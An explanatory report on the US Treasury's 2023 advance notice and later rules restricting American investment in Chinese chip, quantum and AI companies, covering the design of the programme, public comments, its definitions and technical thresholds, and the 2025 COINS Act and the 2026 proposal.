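# The US Treasury's 2023 Advance Notice on Outbound Investment in Chinese AI, Chips and Quantum Technology

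## The executive order, the notice and the path to a rule

On August 9, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14105, known as the Outbound Order. It directed the Treasury Department to ban some American investments in Chinese semiconductor, quantum and artificial intelligence companies, and to require investors to report others. Treasury first outlined the programme the same day in an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which it published in the Federal Register on August 14.

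US agencies usually make a regulation by publishing a full draft, taking comments and then issuing a final text. An advance notice comes before the draft. In it, the agency describes options and asks for information but imposes no requirements. *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023), the advance notice from the U.S. Department of the Treasury, almost entirely describes what Treasury "is considering". It contains 83 numbered questions for the public. Treasury also cautioned that the eventual rules might take approaches the notice did not list. Some of the questions were very basic, such as number 81, on whether researchers had studied the national security costs and benefits of US investment in countries of concern.

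The order, unlike the notice, had legal force. Biden issued it under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most US sanctions. The act lets a president regulate foreign-linked transactions after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. Biden declared one over "countries of concern" that exploit American investment to develop technology for military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber uses. An annex named China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as the only such country.

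Some members of Congress had sought limits on outbound investment since 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), but no bill creating a programme passed. That failure built support for executive action, as Gibson Dunn's *Much Ado About Outbound* (2024) recounts, and the Senate's explanation of a 2023 spending bill gave Treasury 60 days to report what an outbound programme would require. Patrick McHenry, a North Carolina Republican who soon afterwards became chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, objected in an October 2022 letter to the White House. He warned that IEEPA was prone to overuse and that going around Congress would make this worse (McHenry, 2022).

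### The gap Treasury set out to fill

The government already had two main tools for keeping sensitive technology from China. Export controls govern which goods, software and technical data may leave the United States. Inbound review, run by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), examines foreign purchases of American businesses. A Californian venture fund could buy a fifth of a chip start-up in Shanghai without exporting anything or selling an American business, so neither tool would necessarily cover the deal. Treasury wrote in the notice only that "existing tools" did not sufficiently address such risks. A year later, it named export controls and inbound review as the tools it meant to complement, first in draft regulations under the same title (2024) and then in the final rule (2024).

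Treasury's case did not depend on China being short of capital. In May 2023, before the order came out, McHenry (2023) had put it to Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen that China had plenty of its own money, citing a current account surplus of $417.5 billion the year before and $3 trillion in reserves. But officials wrote in the notice that American investments "are often more valuable than capital alone", because investors also bring what Treasury called intangible benefits. A well-known American backer gives a young company standing. It may also help manage the company, introduce it to recruits and customers, and make the next round of funding easier to raise. Treasury added that Beijing can compel companies to hand technology to its military and security services, so those services may also benefit from help given to a commercial firm.

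Largely because of this argument, Treasury wanted the programme to cover deals likely to provide both money and help, but not those likely to provide only money, such as purchases of publicly traded shares.

The evidence for it was thinner than the argument. McHenry asked Yellen for up to ten Chinese technologies that had come out of investments the order would ban, and up to ten examples of know-how that American investors had passed on, with a note of whether investors from elsewhere could have supplied it. He pointed out that US venture capital deals in China had fallen by 87 percent since 2018, and that at their height they had gone mostly to later-stage companies. He also cited the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, which had raised its research spending by 15 percent and its gross profit by 65 percent after Treasury restricted American investment in it under an earlier programme. (The SMIC figures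 show that the company grew under restrictions. They do not show how much it would have grown without them.)

Treasury's public answers stayed general. When a commenter on the 2024 proposal complained that the restrictions were based on unsupported assumptions about Chinese businesses, Treasury pointed to the President's finding in the Outbound Order that countries of concern were exploiting US investment or could do so. In its cost-benefit analysis, Treasury called the benefit of protecting national security "difficult to quantify". A presidential finding may be enough to support a rule legally, but it doesn't establish how much an American investor speeds up a Chinese chip designer's progress. The programme was designed partly to gather data on such deals.

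### Two tiers, and investors who classify their own deals

The design had two tiers. Treasury would ban investments connected with technologies that pose a "particularly acute" threat to national security. For technologies that "may contribute" to the threat, investors could go ahead but would have to notify Treasury. Officials planned both tiers for chips and AI, and only a ban for quantum technology. They expected the notifications to show how much American money was going where, and to inform later policy.

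The obligations apply to a "U.S. person", meaning a US citizen or permanent resident, a company organised under US law, or anyone in the United States. They arise when that person invests in a "covered foreign person", broadly a Chinese person or company engaged in one of the listed technology activities.

Treasury did not plan to review individual transactions, which is the programme's sharpest difference from CFIUS. Instead, the investor has to work out whether a deal is prohibited, notifiable or neither, and act accordingly. In the 2024 proposal, Treasury stated that there would be no licensing process either. The only form of individual treatment was a national interest exemption, which Treasury meant to grant only in exceptional circumstances.

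Treasury was considering civil penalties up to the maximum under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for investors who made a prohibited investment, failed to notify Treasury on time or made material misstatements. The order also let Treasury force the sale of a prohibited holding. Treasury did not propose to apply the rules retroactively, though it reserved the right to ask about deals made after the date of the order.

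Because investors classify their own transactions, the government does not need a large reviewing staff and investors do not have to wait for approval. But investors also bear the burden of every unclear definition, which helps explain much of the comment record.

### Asking the public under an emergency law

Treasury very rarely invites public comment on rules it makes under IEEPA, as the law firm Gibson Dunn pointed out in *Proposed Outbound Investment Regimes Trigger Widespread Commentary Across Many Industries* (2023). The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires agencies to publish a draft rule and take comments, but it exempts rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function. In its 2024 proposal, Treasury said this rulemaking fell under the exemption.

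Treasury consulted anyway because Biden's Outbound Order made the regulations "subject to public notice and comment". Treasury wrote that it therefore had no discretion to skip this step. It said it added an earlier round in 2023 to clarify the programme's intended scope and involve affected parties early. Consultation also made practical sense because investors would have to apply technical definitions themselves, often to companies that no official had looked at, whereas many sanctions rules list named targets.

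The 45-day comment period on the notice closed on September 28, 2023, and Treasury received 60 letters. Adams (2023), in *House Select CCP Committee Leadership Urges the Treasury to Implement Outbound Investment*, reported that Republican Mike Gallagher and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, the leaders of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Yellen at the end of October urging her to put the restrictions into effect. Treasury issued the full draft regulations on June 21, 2024, took comments until August 4 and received over 40 more letters. It issued the final rule on October 28, 2024, which took effect on January 2, 2025, almost 17 months after the notice.

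### Who wrote in, and what they wanted

Business associations sent many of the 60 letters, and banks, law firms, technology companies and individuals sent others. According to Treasury's summary, commenters mostly asked for clearer definitions, alignment with existing US programmes, and a narrow scope that would not hurt American competitiveness.

Gibson Dunn reviewed the letters and identified who had made these requests. The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, wanted Treasury to publish a list of covered companies, as the government does for sanctions and some export controls. Such a list would have spared investors most of the work of determining which companies were covered. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted investors to be able to get an advisory opinion before closing a deal. The Semiconductor Industry Association worried that if the United States acted alone,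 business could move to countries without similar controls. The Investment Company Institute, the trade body for mutual funds and similar funds, called "careful calibration" essential in its letter (ICI, 2023).

A minority wanted the rule to go further. The AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, and the Alliance for American Manufacturing urged broad coverage that would grow over time. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, argued that notification was useless for certain software and AI deals and that Treasury should ban them outright, because the Chinese government has the legal power to obtain technology from "any firm operating in China". His point is a problem for the two-tier design, because Treasury's own account of the threat relies on the same power. Notification makes sense only if some technologies matter less than others even after Beijing has them, which is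 roughly what Treasury assumed.

Treasury answered some of the requests for clarity by including worked examples in its 2024 proposal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote appreciatively in its second letter that the draft reflected feedback from the Chamber and others.

### Objections to the programme as a whole

The China Chamber of International Commerce and other China-based organisations opposed the programme outright. Others, including the Transatlantic Business Initiative, did not want it because they thought existing export controls and sanctions were effective enough and much less invasive. That objection is hard to reconcile with the example of the Shanghai start-up, unless one thinks such investments do little harm. Sanctions could reach the start-up, but only after officials had identified it.

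McHenry's comment on the notice, a letter to Yellen of September 27, 2023, carried the most political weight. According to Gibson Dunn's summary, he argued that Treasury's Office of Investment Security, which oversees CFIUS, had no statutory power to run an outbound programme, and he called the use of IEEPA "novel". He wanted more private American investment in Chinese companies and more American control over them, the opposite of what the administration wanted. His May letter helps explain why, since he wrote there that American venture investors typically acquire control, board seats or non-public technical information, so the security risk falls on China.

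He also thought the wrong office was in charge. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that, at a hearing two weeks before the September letter, he said the Office of Foreign Assets Control, Treasury's sanctions arm, "does this well" and should have the job. His argument was partly about method, since the sanctions office could restrict named companies without restricting the rest of a sector.

A commenter on the 2024 proposal, whom Treasury did not name, took the legal objection further. IEEPA bars the president from regulating the import or export of information. The commenter argued that if the harm comes from intangible benefits such as expertise and professional networks, then Treasury was really trying to regulate the sharing of information. The commenter also noted that the 2018 law creating the post of Assistant Secretary for Investment Security requires the holder's duties to relate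 principally to CFIUS.

Treasury replied that IEEPA "unambiguously authorizes" the president to regulate transactions involving property in which foreigners have an interest. Buying shares in a Chinese company is such a transaction. Giving a company access to expertise or contacts without a covered investment does not qualify, and the rule does not regulate it. Treasury also said that nothing in the 2018 law limits the president's powers under IEEPA, and that the office's budget, staff and time would still go mainly to CFIUS.

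The reply on information fits the wording of the statute well, but it means the outbound rule does not cover an American who coaches a Chinese chip designer without buying a stake in it. That person may pass on exactly the benefits Treasury worried about.

### Congress takes over, and the 2026 proposal

After returning to office in January 2025, President Donald Trump told Treasury in his America First Trade Policy memorandum to review whether to modify or replace the Outbound Order. The final rule stayed in force. Export Compliance Daily's *House Continues to Seek Outbound Investment Deal* (2024) described the House as divided over method, with members such as McHenry preferring to restrict individual companies and others such as Michael McCaul, chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, preferring to target whole technology sectors.

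Congress settled on technology sectors when it enacted the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act on December 18, 2025, as part of the annual defence bill. The act keeps Treasury's two tiers and puts them into the Defense Production Act, so the programme no longer depends on a declared emergency. This removes most of the force of the IEEPA objection for future rules. But the 2024 rule, which still governs deals, rests on Biden's order, and the act does not show that he could have created the programme without Congress. The act lapses after seven years unless Congress renews it, as Military.com reported in *COINS Act* (2026).

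The act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro" to the countries of concern, according to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*. It also adds two sectors, supercomputing and hypersonic systems. On October 22, 2026, Treasury issued draft regulations to implement the act and used a power in it to add biotechnology, according to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026). Wiseman and Tang (2026) wrote in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that the new rules would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many stock purchases.

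The 2026 draft departs most from the notice on AI. It would ban American investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). In 2023 Treasury had said it did not want to impose "sector-wide restrictions", and in 2024 it considered covering the whole AI sector but decided against it because of the economic cost. *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*, by the China-focused research firm Rhodium Group, calls the proposed bans "uncharacteristically broad" for this administration.

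By then, Treasury had received about 100 notifications in roughly 21 months from venture capital firms, asset managers, banks and individuals, according to the draft, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). Comments on the draft close on December 7, 2026, and the act gives Treasury until March 13, 2027, to issue new regulations. The 2024 rule applies in the meantime, and under the draft it would still govern deals made while it was in force.

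## Which investors and deals would be covered

Because investors classify their own deals, they depend heavily on the programme's definitions. An investor has to work out whether it is a U.S. person, whether the company it wants to invest in is a covered foreign person, and whether the rules cover that type of deal. It then checks whether an exception applies. Even if none does, the investor is responsible only for facts it knew, or had reason to know, when it made the deal.

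### The American side

In the notice, the Treasury planned to copy the Outbound Order's definition of a U.S. person "without elaboration or amendment". The definition includes American citizens wherever they live and the foreign branches of American companies.

Commenters worried about the words "any person in the United States" in the definition of a U.S. person. Under that wording, a Singaporean investor who signs a contract while changing planes in San Francisco would be a U.S. person at that moment. Treasury kept the words in the 2024 proposal because it was concerned about people who build up knowledge and contacts while in the country, and it thought travellers could avoid the problem with "advance planning". But it clarified that a foreign company does not become a U.S. person just because it owns an American subsidiary or employs someone in the United States.

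A foreign subsidiary of an American company is not a U.S. person, so American companies could easily have avoided the rules by investing through one. Treasury therefore put duties on the American parent, which must report a subsidiary's notifiable deals and take "all reasonable steps" to prevent its prohibited ones. In the notice, these duties applied when the parent owned 50 percent or more of the subsidiary. The 2024 proposal changed the threshold to more than 50 percent of the votes or of the board's voting power, and extended the duties to foreign funds that a U.S. person advises or runs as general partner.

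Treasury adds direct and indirect holdings together. Suppose an American owns just over half of Company E and 10 percent of Company F, and E owns 41 percent of F. Because the American controls E, Treasury counts all of E's 41 percent as the American's, for a total of 51 percent of F. One commenter doubted that someone with 51 percent of the votes could stop a subsidiary's deal. Treasury answered in the final rule that such an owner should at least be able to influence the subsidiary's compliance systems.

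### Two tests set at 50 percent

A company or individual must usually be a "person of a country of concern" to be a covered foreign person. This includes Chinese citizens and permanent residents (unless they are also US citizens or permanent residents), companies organised or mainly operating in China, and the Chinese government and bodies it controls.

A company based elsewhere is also a person of a country of concern if Chinese persons together own at least 50 percent of it. In an example from the 2024 proposal, six Chinese citizens each hold 10 percent of a company in a third country, so it qualifies with a combined 60 percent. If that company holds 60 percent of the board votes in another foreign company, the other company qualifies too. Neither is a covered foreign person unless it also engages in a listed activity.

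The other 50 percent test concerns a parent company's finances rather than ownership. Under the notice, a parent would be a covered foreign person if its Chinese subsidiaries and branches in the listed activities made up more than half of its consolidated revenue, net income, capital expenditure or operating expenses. The 2024 proposal no longer required the Chinese company to be a subsidiary. A shareholding of any size, a board seat or contractual control would be enough, provided that the financial share was above 50 percent.

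Treasury illustrated this with Company J, which owns 10 percent of each of two Chinese companies, K and L, both engaged in listed activities. K provides 30 percent of J's net income and L provides 21 percent, for a total of 51 percent, so J is a covered foreign person even if it is neither Chinese nor in the technology business. In a second example, L again provides 21 percent of J's net income, but K provides none and instead accounts for 30 percent of J's capital expenditure. Treasury does not add percentages across different measures, so J is not a covered foreign person and investors can buy its shares freely.

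Under this test, even an American company can be a "covered foreign person", which is partly why one commenter wanted Treasury to delete the test. Treasury kept it in the final rule because investors often buy into a holding company rather than the underlying business. Treasury also declined to drop the two spending measures, since an early-stage company can spend heavily while earning almost nothing.

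Other commenters asked Treasury to exclude holdings below 10 or 25 percent. Treasury thought this could leave out important relationships and that companies could manipulate their shareholdings to fall below the threshold. It instead told investors to ignore any contribution below $50,000, so $25,000 of a parent's revenue from a Chinese company would be left out of the sum but $100,000 would be included. This saves some research but will rarely change whether a parent is covered, unless the parent is very small or has many tiny holdings. If a company has no audited accounts, investors may use unaudited ones, then an independent appraisal, and as a last resort a good-faith estimate.

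### No list and no minimum

The Business Roundtable asked Treasury to publish a list of covered companies, but Treasury refused in both the 2024 proposal and the final rule. A list would change often and miss young companies that officials had not heard of, and listed companies could restructure to escape it. A list could also mislead, because buying a few publicly traded shares in a company may be lawful even when buying a controlling stake is not.

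These are good reasons not to limit the programme to a list. They are weaker reasons to reject a list of examples, which some commenters would have accepted. Treasury feared that investors would assume any unlisted company was safe and skip their own checks, but it could have told them not to do so. Without even a partial list, each investor has to repeat the same research on the same well-known companies.

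Treasury declined to create its own list of covered companies, but its 2024 proposal uses existing blacklists to treat some covered companies more harshly. A deal that would normally need only a notification would be prohibited if the Chinese company is on one of several US government lists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. Treasury reasoned that the government had already found such companies to be a threat. A blacklisted company would still be covered only if it engaged in an activity listed in the rules. In the notice, officials had also asked whether to confine part of the AI rules to companies already on a list.

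Commenters also wanted a minimum level of activity, so that a large company would not become a covered foreign person because of one small chip project. Treasury refused this too, arguing that a project's share of a company's finances does not show how much the project matters to national security. It also saw no way to confine an American investor's help to the harmless parts of a business. In the final rule, Treasury confirmed that "any amount" of a listed activity is enough. The activity must be under way at the time of the deal, but a company cannot avoid coverage by pausing its work while it raises money.

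### Which deals count

The notice named four kinds of covered transaction:

- buying shares, or a right to obtain shares later, in a covered foreign person
- lending to one through debt that converts into shares
- a "greenfield" investment, meaning a new operation, that could result in a covered foreign person
- a joint venture with a covered foreign person, or one that could result in one

Treasury did not mean to reach university research collaborations, purchases of raw materials, patent licences or ordinary bank loans.

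The words "could result" were a problem because almost any new electronics plant could one day make chips. In the notice, Treasury asked how an investor could tell which deals were covered. Its 2024 proposal covered new operations and joint ventures if the investor knew that they would engage in a listed activity or intended them to. It also added the conversion of an existing Chinese business to such work. Commenters then asked how anyone would prove intent. In the final rule, Treasury replaced "intends" with "plans", which it can check against business plans, correspondence and presentations to investors. A joint venture is covered if the American partner knows that the venture will engage, or plans to engage, in a listed activity.

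Under the 2024 proposal, buying a convertible note and later converting it into shares were two separate covered transactions. An investor could therefore lawfully buy a note, watch the company move into a prohibited activity, and then be unable to convert. Commenters asked for protection against this. Treasury gave it only for notes and similar rights acquired before the final rule took effect, because otherwise investors could use them to obtain shares they could not buy directly. Treasury suggested that investors get contractual promises about a company's future activities.

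Treasury was more lenient with lenders that take shares as collateral. Seizing the shares after a default is a covered transaction only if the lender knew they were shares in a covered foreign person both when it made or acquired the loan and when it foreclosed. Treasury gave no such relief to banks that buy a Chinese company's shares just before a stock market listing in order to resell them, because it considered that these banks provide both money and help.

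### Exceptions

The main exception is for publicly traded securities and for index, mutual and exchange-traded funds. In 2024 Treasury extended it to shares traded on foreign exchanges or over the counter. An investor loses the exception if it gets a seat on the board or other rights beyond those a minority shareholder usually has.

American companies also needed to keep funding the businesses they already had in China. The notice proposed an exception for money transferred from a US parent to its Chinese subsidiary. The final rule lets the parent support a subsidiary's existing work, even in a listed activity, and new work outside those activities, but not start a new listed activity. Treasury also added an exception for employees paid in shares or options.

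Treasury later widened the exception for earlier commitments. The notice and the 2024 proposal protected only binding capital commitments made before August 9, 2023, the date of the Outbound Order. Treasury wanted to avoid giving investors a reason to sign new commitments while it was still writing the rules. The final rule moved the cutoff to January 2, 2025, when it took effect, so an investor could honour a binding commitment made in March 2024.

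### The limited partner's problem

Pension funds, endowments and wealthy individuals often invest as limited partners, who put money into a fund but do not run it. If the fund is American, it is a U.S. person and has to follow the rules itself. If the fund is foreign, the limited partner may be responsible.

Under the 2024 proposal and the final rule, an American limited partner's investment in a foreign fund is covered if the partner knew when investing that the fund was likely to put money into Chinese chip, quantum or AI companies, and the fund later made a deal that would be covered if an American made it. Treasury gave the example of a new fund with no investments yet, whose manager has mostly backed AI companies in a country of concern and whose prospectus says the fund will do the same. An American who invests in it has reason to know where the money is likely to go. If the fund makes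 a prohibited deal a year later, the American has broken the rule, even though someone else chose the deal.

That makes the exception for smaller limited partners important, and Treasury repeatedly changed its terms. The table uses the example of an American with a passive $5 million stake in a $100 million foreign fund that later invests in a covered Chinese company.

| Version | Terms of the exception | Result for the $5 million stake |
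|---|---|---|
| Notice (2023) | Investment below a threshold still to be set "at a high level" | Unknown |
| 2024 proposal, first option | No more than 50 percent of the fund's assets | Excepted, at 5 percent |
| 2024 proposal, second option | No more than $1 million | Not excepted |
| Final rule (2024) | No more than $2 million, or a binding contractual assurance | Excepted only with the assurance |

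In the notice, Treasury considered measuring the size of the stake, the investor's total assets, or both. A $5 million stake might therefore have been exempt if a small foundation held it, but not if a large pension fund did. Treasury reasoned that large institutions lend more prestige to the companies they back. The 50 percent option focused on influence over the fund, while the $1 million option was simpler to apply but would have covered many more investors.

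The assurance in the final rule is a promise that the fund will not use the American investor's capital for deals that would be prohibited or notifiable if a U.S. person made them. Treasury raised the idea in the notice, asking what contract terms could keep an investor's money out of such deals. The assurance gives large limited partners a practical way to stay in foreign funds. But it does less to keep Chinese companies from benefiting from an investor's prestige, because the fund's manager can still tell a chip company that a famous endowment backs the fund, even if none of the endowment's capital goes to that company.

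### What an investor has reason to know

In the notice, Treasury proposed to hold investors responsible for what they knew and what they should have learned through "a reasonable and appropriate amount of due diligence". It drew on US export control rules, under which deliberately avoiding a fact can amount to knowing it.

The 2024 proposal defined knowledge of a fact as actual knowledge, awareness that the fact was highly probable, or "reason to know" it. An investor that does not make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" may have had reason to know whatever the inquiry would have shown. If an investor makes such an inquiry and still misses the fact, Treasury would not ordinarily hold it liable. Skipping the inquiry does not break the rule if the company turns out not to be a covered foreign person.

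Commenters replied that inquiries in China are hard because the company may be the only source of the information, and public records may be voluminous and not in English. For AI companies, investors may also need to find out how much computing power was used to train a model. Several commenters wanted a safe harbour, meaning guaranteed protection for an investor who asks a set list of questions or obtains written warranties.

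Treasury refused to set a fixed checklist in the final rule. It said it would consider all the circumstances, including obstacles to getting information, and that investors did not have to read everything ever published about a company. But it expected them to compare a company's answers with other sources, including commercial databases. It would not look only at information an investor already had, since this could encourage "purposeful blindness". A checklist would have been easy to game, but without one, a careful investor cannot be sure it did enough unless Treasury examines the deal.

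An investor who learns only after closing that a deal would have been covered must notify Treasury within 30 days of finding out. If the company changes its business after the deal, the investor does not have to sell.

### Americans at foreign funds

In the notice, Treasury planned to ban U.S. persons from "knowingly directing" a foreign deal that would be prohibited for an American. The ban could apply to an American who makes a foreign fund's investment decisions, even though the fund itself is free to invest in a Chinese chip company. One of Treasury's examples was a group of American venture partners who set up a foreign fund to make deals that would be prohibited for Americans.

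The first definition of directing included anyone who "orders, decides, approves, or otherwise causes" a transaction. Commenters asked how senior a person had to be and at what stage of a deal the ban would apply. In the 2024 proposal, Treasury limited the definition to people such as officers, directors and senior advisers who have authority over the decision and use it. Treasury also made clear that the ban applied at any foreign company, not only at funds. An American executive who joins discussions about buying shares in a Chinese quantum computer developer and then votes for the purchase would break the rule, but bank staff who process the payment would not.

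An American at a foreign fund can avoid violating the rules by taking no part in a restricted investment. The notice described a member of a fund's management committee doing this, and the 2024 proposal turned it into a general exception. Under the final rule, the person must stay out of the approval process, the deal documents and negotiations with the Chinese company. The fund can then go ahead with the investment, so it doesn't need to avoid hiring Americans.

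### Notification and its expected cost

In the notice, Treasury asked whether investors should report notifiable deals before or after closing. Commenters warned that reporting before closing could delay deals, and Treasury settled on a deadline of 30 days after closing. For a limited partner, the 30 days start when the foreign fund invests in the Chinese company. Treasury also shortened the list of information it wanted, which in the notice had included the investor's plans for growth. Investors must keep their records for ten years.

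To estimate the cost of complying, Treasury searched the investment database PitchBook and found about 318 deals by 180 American investors in Chinese chip, AI and quantum companies from about 2021 to 2023, or 106 deals a year. It doubled this to 212 because the database probably missed some. For each deal, Treasury allowed 10 hours for understanding the rule, up to 40 for extra research and 50 for the notification, at $221 to $290 an hour. The total was $2.8 million to $6.1 million a year, or roughly $13,000 to $29,000 per deal.

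The low figure assumes no extra research at all, which is hard to reconcile with what Treasury expects of investors. Neither figure includes profits lost on prohibited deals, which Treasury considered too speculative to estimate. On the other hand, Treasury assumed for the calculation that all 212 deals would need a notification.

The roughly 100 notifications that Treasury reported in October 2026 amount to about 57 a year, just over a quarter of that number. Some of the other deals may have been prohibited or outside the rule, and investors may have abandoned others. Some may also have gone unreported. Treasury wrote that it had been monitoring investments that were potentially prohibited or not notified.

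### Deal terms in the 2026 proposal

The 2026 proposal keeps definitions and concepts from the 2024 rule where they fit the COINS Act. The clearest change to the deal terms is the $50,000 floor that Wiseman and Tang reported. The 2024 rule also uses a $50,000 figure, but only to determine which contributions count when an investor calculates a parent company's financial ties to China.

The new dollar minimum would exempt someone who puts $40,000 into a friend's AI start-up in Shenzhen, but not a limited partner with $5 million in a foreign fund. It is also somewhat at odds with Treasury's argument about intangible benefits, because a well-known investor can help a young company a great deal with a small investment.

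## Chips and quantum technology: where the lines were drawn

Once an investor knows that a company is Chinese and that the deal is of a covered type, it still has to find out what the company makes. Treasury planned in the notice to sort chip companies by technical criteria. It would ban investment in companies doing certain advanced work, and require notification for those that design, fabricate or package any other integrated circuit (chip). The notification requirement would have no minimum level of sophistication, so it would cover a company making simple chips for washing machines.

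### Designing, making and packaging a chip

Chipmaking has three main stages. Engineers design the circuit, a factory forms the transistors on a wafer of semiconductor material, and a packaging plant puts the pieces cut from the wafer, called dies, into a protective casing with electrical connections. The stages are often handled by different companies, and Treasury set a separate test for each stage.

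For design, Treasury borrowed entry 3A090 of the Commerce Department's export control list, which covers powerful processors of the kind used to train AI models. For fabrication, it looked mainly at the manufacturing process. An investment in a chip's designer could therefore be allowed while an investment in its manufacturer was prohibited. A smartphone processor is far too slow to meet 3A090, so an American could buy a stake in its Chinese designer and would only have to notify Treasury. But if a Chinese factory makes that processor on a 7-nanometre process, buying a stake in the factory would be prohibited.

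Under the notice, the ban would apply to factories making any of these:

- Logic chips, which carry out calculations, if the factory uses a 16/14-nanometre process or a newer one, or builds non-planar transistors. The nanometre figure is now mostly a name for a generation of technology. Non-planar transistors stand up from the wafer, so the gate that switches them can control the current from several sides and less of it leaks.
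- NAND flash memory, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives, with 128 or more layers of memory cells.
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. Half-pitch is half the distance between repeating features, so a smaller figure means denser memory.
- Chips made from gallium compounds, which handle high frequencies and voltages better than silicon does.
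- Chips using graphene transistors or carbon nanotubes, both largely experimental.
- Chips designed to work at or below 4.5 kelvin (about −269°C), such as control circuits for some quantum computers. The ban would also cover companies that only design these.

Some of these criteria are imprecise. The gallium criterion has no performance threshold, so it covers a factory making gallium nitride circuits for phone chargers as well as one making them for military radar. The logic criterion lists "fully depleted silicon-on-insulator" chips as an example, although engineers usually class that design as planar. An investor could reasonably wonder whether the criterion covers all such chips or only those at 16/14 nanometres and below.

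For packaging, the notice covered companies that stack dies and connect them with vias, which are vertical conductors through the silicon or the moulding around it. Stacking shortens the distance signals travel, so a manufacturer can improve performance without shrinking its transistors.

Treasury also wanted to ban investment in companies that supply chipmakers with design software or "front-end" equipment, the machines that turn a blank wafer into finished circuits. It set no threshold for how advanced the resulting chips must be. An American could therefore invest in a Chinese factory making 20-year-old types of chip, after notifying Treasury, but not in the company that builds the factory's machines. Treasury asked in the notice whether to cover only design software for particular advanced transistors, but it did not narrow the criterion. It later explained in the final rule that it may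 need to restrict technologies "upstream" of those controlled for export. That makes some sense for toolmakers, since a company that builds machines for older chips gains experience it can use to build better machines.

### Telling a supercomputer from a data centre

The notice defined a supercomputer as a machine capable, in theory, of at least 100 petaflops in double precision or 200 in single precision, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is a quadrillion (10^15) calculations per second. Double precision uses 64 bits for each number, which suits detailed physical simulations, and single precision uses 32. The maximum volume is that of a room 65 feet by 64 feet with a 10-foot ceiling.

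The test limits volume because processors placed close together can exchange data fast enough to work on one problem. A large data centre may have the same total computing power but divide it among unrelated jobs. However, the test does not distinguish supercomputers from data centres very well. About 3,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors would reach 200 single-precision petaflops and fit in the room just described, whether they simulated weapons or served hundreds of small businesses.

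Treasury seems to have seen the problem. It asked in the notice whether a threshold without the volume limit could distinguish fast, tightly connected machines from "large datacenters with disparate computing clusters". It invited comments on supercomputers again in the 2024 proposal, but kept the same speed and volume figures in the final rule.

One commenter on the 2024 proposal suggested a separate ban covering the computing clusters needed to train the most advanced AI models, defined partly by network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. This would measure directly how well the processors are connected, rather than inferring it from the size of the room. Treasury said it would consider something similar in future but needed more time, partly to avoid affecting clusters used for consumer or commercial purposes.

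### Why quantum technology had only a ban

Quantum computers calculate using properties of quantum states, such as superposition and entanglement. A sufficiently capable one could break widely used encryption, and Treasury also worried about the security of military communications.

Treasury did not explain in the notice why it wanted no notification tier for quantum technology. Its reasoning in the final rule suggests that it saw no quantum computers equivalent to the older chips it was content to monitor, because even "incremental advances in quality and speed" would probably help a country build a code-breaking machine. For quantum sensors and networks, it banned investment only where the technology had certain uses, and did not regulate the rest.

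The drawback is that Treasury learns little about investment in the rest. The roughly 100 notifications it had received by October 2026 concerned chips and AI, according to the 2026 proposal. They would not show whether American money was going into, say, Chinese quantum sensors for hospitals.

Treasury set no minimum size for a quantum computer, so a teaching machine with two qubits (quantum bits) counts. The notice also named two cooling devices. A dilution refrigerator mixes two forms of helium to reach temperatures within a few thousandths of a degree of absolute zero, which many quantum computers need. A two-stage pulse-tube cryocooler uses pressure waves in helium gas to reach about 4 kelvin, and often provides the initial cooling for a dilution refrigerator. Both are also ordinary equipment in low-temperature physics laboratories.

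Quantum sensors can measure gravity, magnetic fields or time very precisely. They may help geologists find minerals, doctors study the brain or submarines navigate without satellites. Treasury planned to cover only sensors "designed to be exclusively used" for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance purposes, in order to leave out medical and geological ones. Similarly, it planned to cover only quantum networks designed exclusively for secure communications. The main example is quantum key distribution, which lets two parties share an encryption key and detect any eavesdropper.

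### What Treasury changed in 2024

The 2024 proposal widened most of these criteria. WilmerHale's (2024) comparison of the two texts shows that Treasury then carried them into the final rule almost word for word.

| Banned area | Notice (2023) | 2024 proposal and final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Exclusively for chip design | For designing chips or advanced packaging |
| Fabrication equipment | Exclusively for making chips in volume | Designed for making chips in volume |
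| Other chipmaking items | None | Equipment for advanced packaging in volume; items exclusively for extreme ultraviolet lithography |
| Chip design | Above 3A090 thresholds, or for 4.5 kelvin and below | At or above 3A090.a thresholds, or for 4.5 kelvin and below |
| Chip fabrication | The six criteria listed earlier | Unchanged |
| Packaging | Three-dimensional, using vias | 2.5- or three-dimensional, by any advanced method |
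| Supercomputers | Installing, or selling to other companies | Developing, producing, installing or selling |
| Quantum computers | Producing a computer or either cooling device | Developing a computer or producing any critical component |
| Quantum sensors | Developing, exclusively for listed uses | Developing or producing, if designed or intended for listed uses |
| Quantum networks | Developing, exclusively for secure communications | Developing or producing, for secure communications, linking quantum computers, or military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use |

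The word "exclusively" would have made the notice's criteria easy to avoid. A software company could have added a feature for designing circuit boards and argued that its product was no longer only for chips. For quantum sensors and networks, Treasury had asked about replacing "exclusively" with "primarily", but the final rule instead considers what the product was designed for or what the company intends. The rule covers a Chinese company that designs a gravity sensor for mining and then plans to supply it to the navy, which the notice's wording probably would not have done.

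Treasury kept the word "exclusively" in its language on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses very short-wavelength light to print the finest patterns on chips. Without that word, a supplier of ordinary pumps or chemicals could be covered because one of its customers used them in an EUV machine.

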